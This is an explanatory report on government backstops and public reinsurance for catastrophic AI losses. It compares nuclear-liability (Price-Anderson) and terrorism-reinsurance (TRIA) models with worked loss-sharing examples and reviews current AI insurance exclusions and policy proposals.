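# Government backstops and public reinsurance for extreme AI losses

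## How a public layer above private insurance works

A government backstop is a promise, made before any disaster, that the state will pay losses above a stated amount. Many governments already cover part of the losses from terrorism, floods and nuclear accidents, which private insurers have been unwilling to cover alone. Since 2025, insurers in the United States have sought the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and a very large AI disaster would cost more than any one insurer or AI developer could pay. In 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, urged Congress in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages, but Congress has not adopted the proposal.

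### How a loss passes through the layers

An insurer agrees to pay a customer's losses up to a limit in return for a yearly premium. Some policies cover damage to the customer's own property or business. Liability policies pay people the customer has harmed, and most of the argument over AI is about this kind of policy. The customer, or policyholder, usually pays the first part of any loss, called the retention (or the deductible in household policies).

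For large risks, several payers divide the loss into layers, each covering a higher range of amounts than the last. The invented figures below show how one set of layers would split a moderate loss and a severe one.

| Band of the loss | Payer | Share of a $400 million loss | Share of a $5 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $50 million | Policyholder | $50 million | $50 million |
| $50 million to $150 million | Insurer | $100 million | $100 million |
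| $150 million to $500 million | Reinsurer | $250 million | $350 million |
| $500 million to $3 billion | Industry pool | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| Above $3 billion | State | nothing | $2 billion |

Every row uses the same calculation. If a layer runs from A to B and the loss is L, the layer's payer owes nothing when L is below A. When L is above A, the payer owes L minus A, up to B minus A.

A reinsurer insures insurers. In the example, the insurer has sold the firm $450 million of cover. It bears the first $100 million itself and has bought reinsurance for the rest. The firm deals only with its own insurer and may never learn who the reinsurers are. Reinsurers can take on such sums because they collect premiums from many countries and for many kinds of hazard. Insurers and reinsurers can also pass risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their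 money if a specified disaster happens.

In an industry pool, firms that share a hazard pay for one another's accidents. The pool can be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which builds up funds in advance. It can also rely on retrospective premiums, which each member owes only after another member's accident, as in the American nuclear scheme. The state's layer comes last. The state can charge for it beforehand, or pay first and recover the money later through surcharges on policyholders or firms, a process called recoupment.

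Top layers are expensive for private firms to provide even though they rarely pay out. Suppose the state's band in the example covered exactly $2 billion and had a 1-in-200 chance each year of being used up. Its average cost would be $10 million a year. A private insurer would still need access to the full $2 billion at all times, and whoever supplied it would want a return every year. A government can borrow the money after a loss and repay it over decades through taxes or surcharges.

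In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that private insurance would come under strain when losses from one AI catastrophe reached the low tens of billions of dollars, and they expect governments to supply most of the capacity beyond that. Several of the contributors work for insurers and brokers, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover. The estimate describes what the whole market might bear if it organised itself, which is far more than anyone can buy for AI today.

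### Why a shared model defeats the spreading of risk

Insurance depends on losses that average out. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year, independently of one another. An insurer that covers them all expects 100 claims a year, or $1 billion, with a standard deviation of about ten claims, or $100 million. Premiums somewhat above $1 billion and a modest reserve will nearly always be enough. If all 10,000 firms instead run the same AI model, and the loss comes from a defect in that model, again with a 1% chance, the average cost is still $1 billion a year. But each year there is now a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance that every firm claims, for a total of $100 billion. Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by signing up more customers, but adding customers who use the same model only increases the possible loss.

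Real AI risk lies somewhere between these cases, but even a correlation of 0.01 between any two firms' losses would raise the typical variation in the example tenfold, to about $1 billion. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80 percent of the market for the general-purpose models on which other companies build. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, fears that a single provider's mistake could turn into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Several things reduce the danger. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a rival's model ready as a substitute, and providers patch flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues found no major loss so far from an attack on a weakness common to all models. That is reassuring about the past few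 years, but it is weak evidence of how large losses would be in a rare bad year.

### Private AI cover in late 2026

Before the current wave of exclusions, AI losses fell under general liability, professional and cyber policies because no wording excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), and insurers collected no premium for it. In September 2026, Rosanes reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' wording still did not address AI and that the market had no clear standard.

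The change began when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the Verisk subsidiary that drafts the standard policy forms most American insurers use, published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025. Insurers could use them from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that a contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job might find a later claim excluded. It also cites a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found no such exclusions on file in mid-2025 and 4,078 state-level records by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files in many states is counted many times in that total. More than 60 insurer groups have filed exclusions, including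 Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, according to CSIS.

In the United States, each state regulates insurance and its commissioner reviews new policy wording. Commissioners have generally not blocked insurers from excluding AI. The Information reported in April 2026 that they had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to do so, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association known as the Big "I", gives a lower figure from Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings. In that data, which runs from January to 21 April, regulators had approved over 41 percent and rejected less than 1 percent. The two counts probably cover different sets of filings, and many in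 the lower count were presumably still waiting for a decision.

Approval gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and many insurers file forms to keep the option open. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Large losses have not driven the change so far. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). There is therefore strong evidence that insurers are allowed to exclude AI losses, but little evidence that they have done so at renewal.

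A small specialist market sells policies that expressly cover AI. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports a range of $2 million to $50 million across the market. Accumulation risk, the chance that one event triggers many claims at once, helps explain why limits aren't higher. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers for now manage this risk bluntly, with low limits and clauses that exclude failures at the company supplying the underlying model. A business with one of these policies may therefore be covered for its own mistakes with AI but not for a model failure that hits every customer at once.

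Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can buy somewhat more cover. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The figure came from people familiar with the policy and is now more than a year old. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, although the company separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. These contracts don't bind injured third parties, who can still sue.

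### One accident, four public instruments

Proposals for a backstop differ most over who should pay for a very large loss, so it helps to compare them on one example. Suppose a fault in one developer's model causes an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and the developer is legally responsible for all of it. Suppose also that the developer can pay $20 billion from its assets and insurance combined. If its insurance limit matched the one reported for OpenAI, insurance would supply $300 million of that. The victims would bear the remaining $80 billion of harm unless someone else paid.

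Economists call such a developer judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. A roofer with $50,000 in assets who burns down a $2 million building will lose $50,000, however large the judgment against him. Similarly, a $100 billion accident would cost the developer's owners no more than a $20 billion one, since either would take everything the company has.

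Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A warehouse owner with full fire cover has less reason to maintain the sprinklers than one who must pay the first $500,000 of any fire loss himself. Retentions like this exist largely to reduce moral hazard, which can arise in any layer, whether a private insurer or a government covers it.

A state that decides to carry some of the $80 billion has four main instruments.

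A government can reinsure insurers, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. Insurers sell the policies and pay the claims, and the government reimburses part of what they pay above a retention. Public money therefore reaches victims only through private policies. If an AI developer has only $300 million of liability cover, reinsuring that policy cannot get victims more than $300 million. They might recover more from their own property and business policies if those policies do not exclude AI. Reinsurance can cover a $100 billion accident only if the government's promise first persuades insurers to sell much more cover than they do now.

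Alternatively, the government can agree to indemnify the firm at fault for damages above a stated amount, as the United States did for nuclear reactor operators in 1957. Victims still bring their claims against the developer and must establish that it is liable. If the developer owes $100 billion and the threshold is $20 billion, the developer pays everything it has and the government pays the remaining $80 billion. The arrangement can work without a private insurer, though a legislature may require the firm to buy private cover first.

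When the state sells cover directly, it is the insurer, with its own policies, premiums and limits, as in the American flood programme. The state could sell liability policies to developers, or policies against AI losses to the businesses and households that might suffer them. What victims recover depends on who bought cover and how much. If the developer had bought $30 billion of public liability cover on top of its own $20 billion, its victims would recover half of their $100 billion in losses.

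Finally, a government can compensate victims from a fund. Applicants must show that they suffered a defined injury, but they often don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The American programme for vaccine injuries works this way and is funded by a tax on each dose. After the $100 billion accident, the developer's position would depend on the statute, which could let the fund pursue it for its $20 billion or bar all claims against it. A fund counts as a backstop only if the law creates it before the disaster, because nobody could have relied on money that a legislature votes afterwards.

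Whichever instrument a government chooses, the amount at which public payment begins strongly affects who bears the loss. In the indemnity example, if the threshold fell from $20 billion to $5 billion, victims would still receive $100 billion. The developer would keep $15 billion that it could have paid, and the government's bill would rise to $95 billion unless an industry pool covered some of the loss above $5 billion.

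## The case for a layered scheme modelled on nuclear liability

Several proposals for an AI backstop are modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that governs liability for accidents at American nuclear plants. The worst conceivable reactor accident would have cost more than any operator or insurer could pay, and extreme AI losses pose the same problem. The Act now requires private firms to cover more than $16 billion of harm from a single accident, and taxpayers have paid almost nothing. However, the federal government has provided no layer of coverage for large reactors since 1982, so the nuclear precedent is better evidence for making an industry pool its losses than for a public backstop.

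### How the Act divides a loss

In 1957 private insurers could offer about $60 million of liability cover for a reactor. Congress required operators to buy all of it and promised that the government would indemnify them for up to $500 million more. It also set a liability cap (a legal limit on what a responsible party can be made to pay) of $560 million per accident, the sum of the two layers.

Private insurance is still the bottom layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires operators of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. This is now $500 million per site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A single pool of insurers and reinsurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance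 and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3 percent of the cover.

If harm to the public exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor had the accident. The pool has 95 reactors, including a closed one in California whose owner still takes part, so it can raise about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 percent brings the total, including the first $500 million, to about $16.3 billion. These are retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident, so the pool holds no fund beforehand.

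The owners would also pay slowly, because their premiums cannot exceed $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The pool could therefore supply at most $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay in full. Section 2210 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code lets the NRC ask Congress to advance the money or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury, and later premiums repay the debt with interest. The NRC can also guarantee the premiums of an owner who cannot pay, in return for a claim on that owner's plant and revenue. Public money would help victims sooner, but the industry would still bear most of the loss.

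A further rule, liability channelling, requires reactor owners to accept all liability to the public for nuclear damage. After a severe release they also give up most legal defences, so victims must prove that the accident harmed them but not that the operator was careless. Because dedicated nuclear cover exists, every other property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents. The AI exclusions that insurers have been filing since 2025 resemble that nuclear exclusion, but Congress has created no dedicated AI cover to take over the excluded claims.

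The federal layer began to shrink in 1975, when Congress made every owner liable for a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor. Congress left the liability cap at $560 million, so each new dollar of private money replaced a dollar of federal indemnity. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC to send to Congress, that the federal indemnity for large reactors in effect ended in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. The owners' $400 million and the insurers' $160 million then covered the whole $560 million. Congress later raised the owners' premiums and let the cap rise with them.

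The table shows who would have paid for an accident that reached the cap. The 1978 figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court, which reviewed the Act that year.

| Payer | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| Reactor owners, after the accident | nothing | $315 million | $15.8 billion |
| Federal government | $500 million | $105 million | nothing |
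| Cap on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

### What lies above the industry pool

If an accident costs more than the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". The NRC must survey the damage and report to Congress. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage. But the Act sets aside no money for payments above the cap and, the Congressional Research Service notes, names no source for them. Congress remains free to recover the cost through a special tax on reactor operators.

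A victim would therefore have a strong political claim but no guaranteed sum. Congress made the commitment in advance, as a backstop requires, but it cannot force a later Congress to appropriate money. The later Congress could pay every claim in full, pay some of them, or require the industry to pay.

AI proposals often describe this arrangement as a government layer. Trout and colleagues present Price-Anderson as three tiers, with the government covering the third, and give an older figure of about $13 billion for the industry pool. CSIS says the federal government "stands behind both" private layers. Those descriptions fit the law for large reactors between 1975 and 1982. The difference matters for AI because supporters point to a system that has protected the public cheaply for decades, and for most of that time the government has had no fixed obligation to pay for an accident at a large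 reactor.

Some nuclear liability schemes do include a layer of public money. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the United States still indemnifies operators above their private cover, up to a total of $560 million. It also indemnifies contractors who run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which examines nuclear liability as a model for AI, reports that Europe's Paris Convention provides at least €700 million of private insurance, then €500 million of national cover, then €300 million backed jointly by member states. A legislator who wanted the state to carry a defined share of AI losses would learn more from these arrangements than from the rules for large American reactors, although the European total of €1.5 billion would cover less than 2 percent of a $100 billion accident.

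### What the nuclear record can support

The largest payout under Price-Anderson followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living costs and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and some did. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million in claims and $29 million in expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

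Arceneaux and colleagues count claims over 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, which cost insurers about $522 million. No accident has cost more than the private insurance layer covers, so reactor owners have never paid a retrospective premium. The record is good evidence that a single insurer pool can get money to victims quickly after a modest accident, but it is little evidence of whether 95 owners would pay $158 million per reactor after a severe one.

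A severe accident could exhaust both layers. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $200 billion of damage, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service, which counts only damages to the public, puts the figure at more than $90 billion. It calculates that liability for a similar accident at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the owners' premiums would apply separately to each of the three reactors.

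Critics call the cap a subsidy to the nuclear industry, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether it was constitutional. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two planned plants argued that Congress could not limit their right to damages. A district judge agreed, finding that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in exchange.

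The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The justices found the cap rational because Congress wanted private firms to build reactors and they would not do so without one. They called the Act a "reasonably just substitute" for ordinary lawsuits, because victims gained a guaranteed fund and no longer had to prove fault. They also relied on the low probability of an accident whose damages exceeded the fund, and on Congress's commitment to act if one happened. The Court left open whether victims of such an accident could claim that the government had taken their property without compensation.

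Some of this reasoning would apply to AI. A law that capped developers' liability in exchange for a guaranteed fund and no-fault claims would resemble the one the Court upheld, whereas a cap with no fund would be harder to defend. The argument about incentives fits AI less well. The Court doubted that the cap would make operators careless, partly because the NRC's licensing remained strict and partly because a utility would itself probably suffer the greatest damage in an accident. Three Mile Island soon supported the second point, since cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid for harm to the public. An AI developer whose model damages hospitals or power grids loses customers and reputation, but its own data centres may be untouched.

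### Nuclear-style proposals for AI

The most detailed liability rule comes from *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which would make developers of frontier models liable for Critical AI Occurrences, Trout's term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (biological weapons, for example) or what was damaged.

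Developers' liability would be strict, exclusive and limited, as in nuclear law. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. Under exclusive liability, they could claim only against the developer, even if another company had built the model into a product. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply, and that customers can do less to prevent them as models act with less supervision. Exclusivity also makes better use of insurers' capital. If victims could sue a developer and its thousands of customers over the same accident, all of their insurers would need to hold money against it.

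Trout would also make insurance compulsory. A developer that could not pay the damages from a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium would give them an outside estimate of the risk every year. Trout expects insurers of such rare accidents to inspect their customers and fund safety research, as nuclear insurers do, because a single pool would hold all the business and no rival could exploit its findings.

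A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), deals with losses too large for any insurer. Under its proposal, every developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a federal indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout wants that fee to depend on risk, which nuclear fees never did. The Price-Anderson fee is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, so a typical reactor of three million kilowatts would owe $90,000 a year, before any reduction for private cover, however well its owner ran it.

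The government would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers, each year. It would ask, for example, how likely a given disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. It would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. Under this scoring rule, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, a respondent who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating what it owes. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The programme would also have an expiry date or shift more of the risk to private firms over time.

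*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, unlike its nuclear counterpart, which reactor owners pay into only after a rare and very large accident. If the pool took no part in a $100 billion accident, the loss would pass straight from private insurance to the federal reinsurer. Because reinsurance reaches victims only through private policies, the first tier would need to be far larger than the $300 million in coverage that OpenAI reportedly secured.

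In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson (2025) proposes a broader scheme, similar to Price-Anderson, for AI products in fields such as health care and transport, with a pricing model and public oversight. Henson argues that AI harms are too unpredictable for insurers to price in the usual way. That may hold for new products, but unlike reactors, medical tools and self-driving cars have many makers and frequent, mostly modest losses. Insurers can learn to price such losses from experience. The nuclear model suits a small industry with a remote chance of an enormous accident, which better describes frontier AI development.

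The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues gives the most detail on how the industry might cover its share of losses. They suggest a mutual for the frontier developers, which would also pay for safety research, and residual liability, under which the other developers would pay what a bankrupt one could not. A government backstop would sit above these layers, and in return the state could demand security measures, transparency and premiums. The state could also give insurers summary scores from classified model tests, which no private evaluator could produce. They call their discussion preliminary and do not commit to a size for any layer. CSIS reads their sketch as implying roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

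In his CSIS paper, Gregory Allen recommends that the government first build a national database of AI incidents and that state and federal regulators map which losses insurers have excluded. Congress would then decide how much industry should pay before federal money is used, and define in law which model failures qualify and how large the loss must be. Allen argues that a backstop created without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect private AI insurance to develop much as cyber cover did. Allen replies that, if they are right, the backstop would never be triggered and would cost nothing.

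That reply assumes the promise has no effect until someone calls on it, which is doubtful if the promise leads developers to take more risk. The staging is also weak because a database will mostly collect small, frequent incidents, such as wrong medical codes and false invoices, which are a poor guide to the chance of a $100 billion accident. Trout expects that loss records will never be enough for such rare events. Nuclear insurers have the same problem, so they model how an accident could unfold instead. Incident data would help Congress decide where ordinary insurance should end, but would help much less in deciding how large the public layer needs to be. Waiting for the data would delay that second decision without making it much better informed.

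### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

A retrospective pool works best when it has many members and each can afford its share. If six companies counted as frontier developers and had to raise the same $15 billion as the nuclear pool, in equal shares and over the same number of years, each would owe $2.5 billion in total.

| | 95 reactors | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total owed by each | $158 million | $2.5 billion |
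| Most that each could owe in one year | $24.7 million | about $390 million |
| Share of the pool lost if one cannot pay | about 1 percent | about 17 percent |

Each developer would owe 16 times as much as a reactor does, and more than the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Equal shares would also be hard to justify when three companies supply over 80 percent of the market. If those three paid 80 percent of the pool, each would owe $4 billion. Large technology companies could pay that much, particularly over six years, but a company that depends entirely on new investment might not be able to.

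Pool members would also owe their premiums after an accident, when AI developers might be least able to pay. Most utilities would still be selling electricity after an accident at another company's reactor, but after an AI catastrophe, businesses might stop buying from every developer at once and investors might withdraw. Trout and colleagues expect a serious accident to damage the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear pools have the same problem to a degree, since Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after Fukushima. A mutual that collected money in advance would be safer, although its members would have to leave billions of dollars idle.

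One advantage of a small group is that each member has a great deal to lose from another's carelessness. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. AI developers with billions of dollars at stake would have at least as much reason to watch one another. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would be more reluctant than utilities to let rivals inspect their work.

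### Where the cap would fall

The table shows the effect of a cap in the $100 billion accident from the previous section, in which the developer at fault could pay $20 billion from its assets and insurance. It compares ordinary liability with two versions of a nuclear-sized scheme for six developers. The first caps total liability at the $16.3 billion that the nuclear layers would supply. The second has no cap, and the other five developers contribute only after the one at fault has paid everything it has. Figures are in billions of dollars, rounded.

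| Payer | Ordinary liability | Nuclear-sized layers with a cap | Same shares from rivals, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at fault and its insurers | 20 | 3.1 | 20 |
| Five other developers | 0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Total private money | 20 | 16.3 | 33.1 |
| Left to victims or the state | 80 | 83.7 | 66.9 |

Under the capped scheme, victims would receive $3.7 billion less than from a fully successful lawsuit, unless Congress voted more. The developer that caused the accident would pay its $2.6 billion share of the pool and keep about $17 billion. This comparison is a little unfair to the cap, because victims who sued would have to prove their case and might wait years for a bankruptcy court, whereas the nuclear rules give them a guaranteed sum without proof of fault. If the developer had only $5 billion, its victims would be much worse off without the scheme.

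Whether a cap helps victims depends on whether the developer is worth more than the cap. If the developer could pay exactly $16.3 billion, victims would receive the same sum with or without the cap. Google's parent company could probably pay the whole $100 billion, so capping its liability at $16.3 billion would move almost $84 billion of its costs onto victims or taxpayers.

Trout's proposal largely avoids this result, because it sets the cap well above what the developer could probably pay and requires insurance up to that level. He argues that judgment-proof firms' losses are already limited, so a high cap backed by insurance would be an improvement. He adds that unlimited liability would make premiums unaffordable, and that a cap far above about $200 billion would discourage development without making developers more careful. The difficulty is finding the cover, since compulsory insurance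 cannot work until someone offers it at the required level. With a cap of $50 billion, the developer in the example could pay $20 billion, and the other $30 billion would have to come from its five rivals, at $6 billion each, or from the state.

Of the options in the table, an uncapped version with residual industry liability gets the most private money to victims, and it leaves the developer at fault exposed to the full loss. Its main drawback is that rivals would owe billions for an accident they did not cause and could only partly prevent. Some of them might stay out of frontier development, and investors would probably demand a higher return from the others.

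### Accidents without a site

*Insurance*, American Nuclear Insurers' description of its policies, says that the cover applies to operations at a defined site and to transport. Radiation has an identifiable source, and most victims live near it. A frontier model, by contrast, runs in many data centres and inside thousands of other companies' products, and it can harm people in many countries at once. Reddy argues in a blog post on insurance and AI liability that Price-Anderson worked because the chain from reactor failure to injury was clear. If a model contributed to a biological attack through several intermediate steps, it would be much harder to show that the model caused the deaths.

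The law can answer part of this objection by targeting the company regardless of where its model runs, as Reddy also argues. Nuclear law does this by placing liability on the licensed operator, and the NRC notes that the cover extends to accidents during transport and those caused by theft or sabotage. A similar AI rule could hold a developer responsible for its model in a customer's product, or even for a stolen copy. Identifying the companies need not be hard either. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from June 2026, defines large frontier developers as those that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CSIS. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares ways of sharing AI losses, finds the membership of a pool hard to define, but the pool it describes would reinsure insurers whose customers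 use AI, a much larger and vaguer group.

Proving causation is harder. Exclusive liability spares victims from having to divide blame between a developer and its customers, but they must still show that a particular model caused their loss. Reddy suggests requiring developers to keep the information investigators would need to reconstruct events, and having the law presume causation in some cases. A presumption would make compensation more reliable, but developers would pay for some harm they did not cause, and their insurers would charge for that uncertainty. Nuclear law has trouble with causation too, because a cancer patient who lived near a reactor may never be able to show that radiation caused the illness. Arceneaux and colleagues discuss relaxing the standard of proof in such cases.

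Lawmakers would also need to decide what counts as a single accident. Price-Anderson applies its cap to each incident, so the number of incidents determines how much money is available. If one flaw in a model injured the customers of 1,000 businesses, the cap might apply once or 1,000 times. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also warns that disputes may arise over which events insurance covers as an "AI incident". If there were victims abroad, each country could claim part of one fund. The nuclear treaty that the United States belongs to would add only about $57 million to compensation for an American accident.

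The nuclear scheme also depends on the power to license, which no American regulator has over AI. Reactor owners buy insurance and promise to pay for one another's accidents because the NRC would otherwise refuse them a licence. The NRC can also revoke the licence of an owner who defaults on a premium it has guaranteed. Stetler offers his three tiers as an alternative to licensing, which leaves open how the government would collect billions of dollars from a developer that refused to pay. Lawmakers could use fines, or bar uninsured developers from releasing models, much as states bar uninsured drivers from the roads. Trout's indemnity programme would go further and require developers to take part in the latest risk survey before training a new frontier model, which would in effect be a licensing requirement.

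## The case for reinsuring insurers, as after September 11

A backstop for insurers would not require a new power to license AI developers, because governments already regulate insurers and can tell them what cover to offer. Its supporters fear that after an AI disaster, insurers would stop covering AI and businesses would cut back on whatever they could no longer insure, adding to the damage. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), under which the federal government reinsures that cover.

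### How terrorism cover disappeared

Before the attacks, ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge, often because they did not mention it. Insurers paid about $59 billion in 2024 dollars for September 11 losses, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Insurers that had relied on reinsurers to reimburse most of their losses could hardly keep selling the same cover without them.

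Insurers needed permission from state regulators to exclude terrorism, and most regulators had given it by early 2002 (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Any terrorism cover that remained was expensive (Webel 2019, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*). AI cover has followed a similar path, from policies that did not mention the risk to exclusions that regulators approved, but insurers have begun to exclude AI before any comparable loss.

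The withdrawal mattered because a bank's decision to lend can depend on insurance, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* notes. Many loan agreements required borrowers to hold cover that no longer existed. Trout and colleagues report that the lack of cover halted major construction projects and grounded commercial flights. Congress justified TRIA by warning that the shortage could delay construction and property sales and sharply raise rents.

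There is good evidence that insurers withdrew, but much less evidence of how far the withdrawal itself harmed the economy. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks, including lost output, at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars. They attribute $56 billion of that to the loss of life and property and the bulk of the total to fear among consumers, but give no separate figure for missing insurance. Hemenway and Webel describe a standstill in lending or property deals as something people expected or feared, and neither says how many projects or loans it stopped.

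Trout and colleagues argue that AI could produce a worse version of the same sequence. Insurers surprised by claims they had not priced into their premiums would rush to exclude AI, and companies would stop deploying it. In their worst case, a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage would cost several trillion dollars in lost output, at least 20 times the direct damage. By comparison, the total cost of September 11 was less than three times the value of the lives and property lost. They base the higher multiple on scenarios for cyber catastrophes and on an economy that depends heavily on AI investment, so it is a possible outcome rather than a forecast.

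Losing insurance does the most harm when someone who can stop a transaction insists on cover. CSIS gives the example of 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload and Iran's exports plummeted. Business customers also routinely ask suppliers for proof of insurance, but it is unclear how many will insist on AI cover. Enterprise spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, but the standard exclusions became available only in 2026, so that growth is weak evidence of how companies will behave without cover.

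### How the Treasury shares a terrorism loss

TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability policy, on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. Insurers may charge for it, and customers may decline it. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, insurers pay their customers and then ask the Treasury to reimburse part of the cost.

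The Treasury pays nothing until the industry's insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a calendar year. Each insurer must also bear a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before in the kinds of insurance TRIA covers. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent of its losses and the insurer pays 20 percent. The programme stops at $100 billion of insured losses in a year, including both private and public payments, and an insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing beyond that. These terms apply until the programme expires at the end of 2027.

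Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion of relevant premium last year and an attack costs it $1.4 billion. Its deductible is $400 million, which leaves $1 billion to share. The insurer pays $200 million of that and the Treasury pays $800 million, so the insurer bears $600 million in all. The Treasury pays 0.8 × (L − 0.2P) if the loss exceeds the deductible, where P is the insurer's premium and L is its loss. The table applies the formula to the same insurer, assuming that the industry's losses have passed $200 million.

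| Insurer's loss | Insurer pays | Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing |
| $1.4 billion | $600 million | $800 million |
| $5 billion | $1.32 billion | $3.68 billion |

Insurers as a group would bear more of the losses from a large attack than the Treasury's 80 percent share suggests. They earned $327 billion of relevant premium in 2025, so their deductibles for 2026 add up to about $65 billion. If a $100 billion loss fell on them in proportion to premium, they would pay about $72 billion and the Treasury $28 billion. The Treasury could later recover its share through surcharges on policyholders, but the law requires this only when insurers have paid less than a set amount, $58.7 billion in 2026. A real attack would hit some insurers much harder than others, so the Treasury would pay more.

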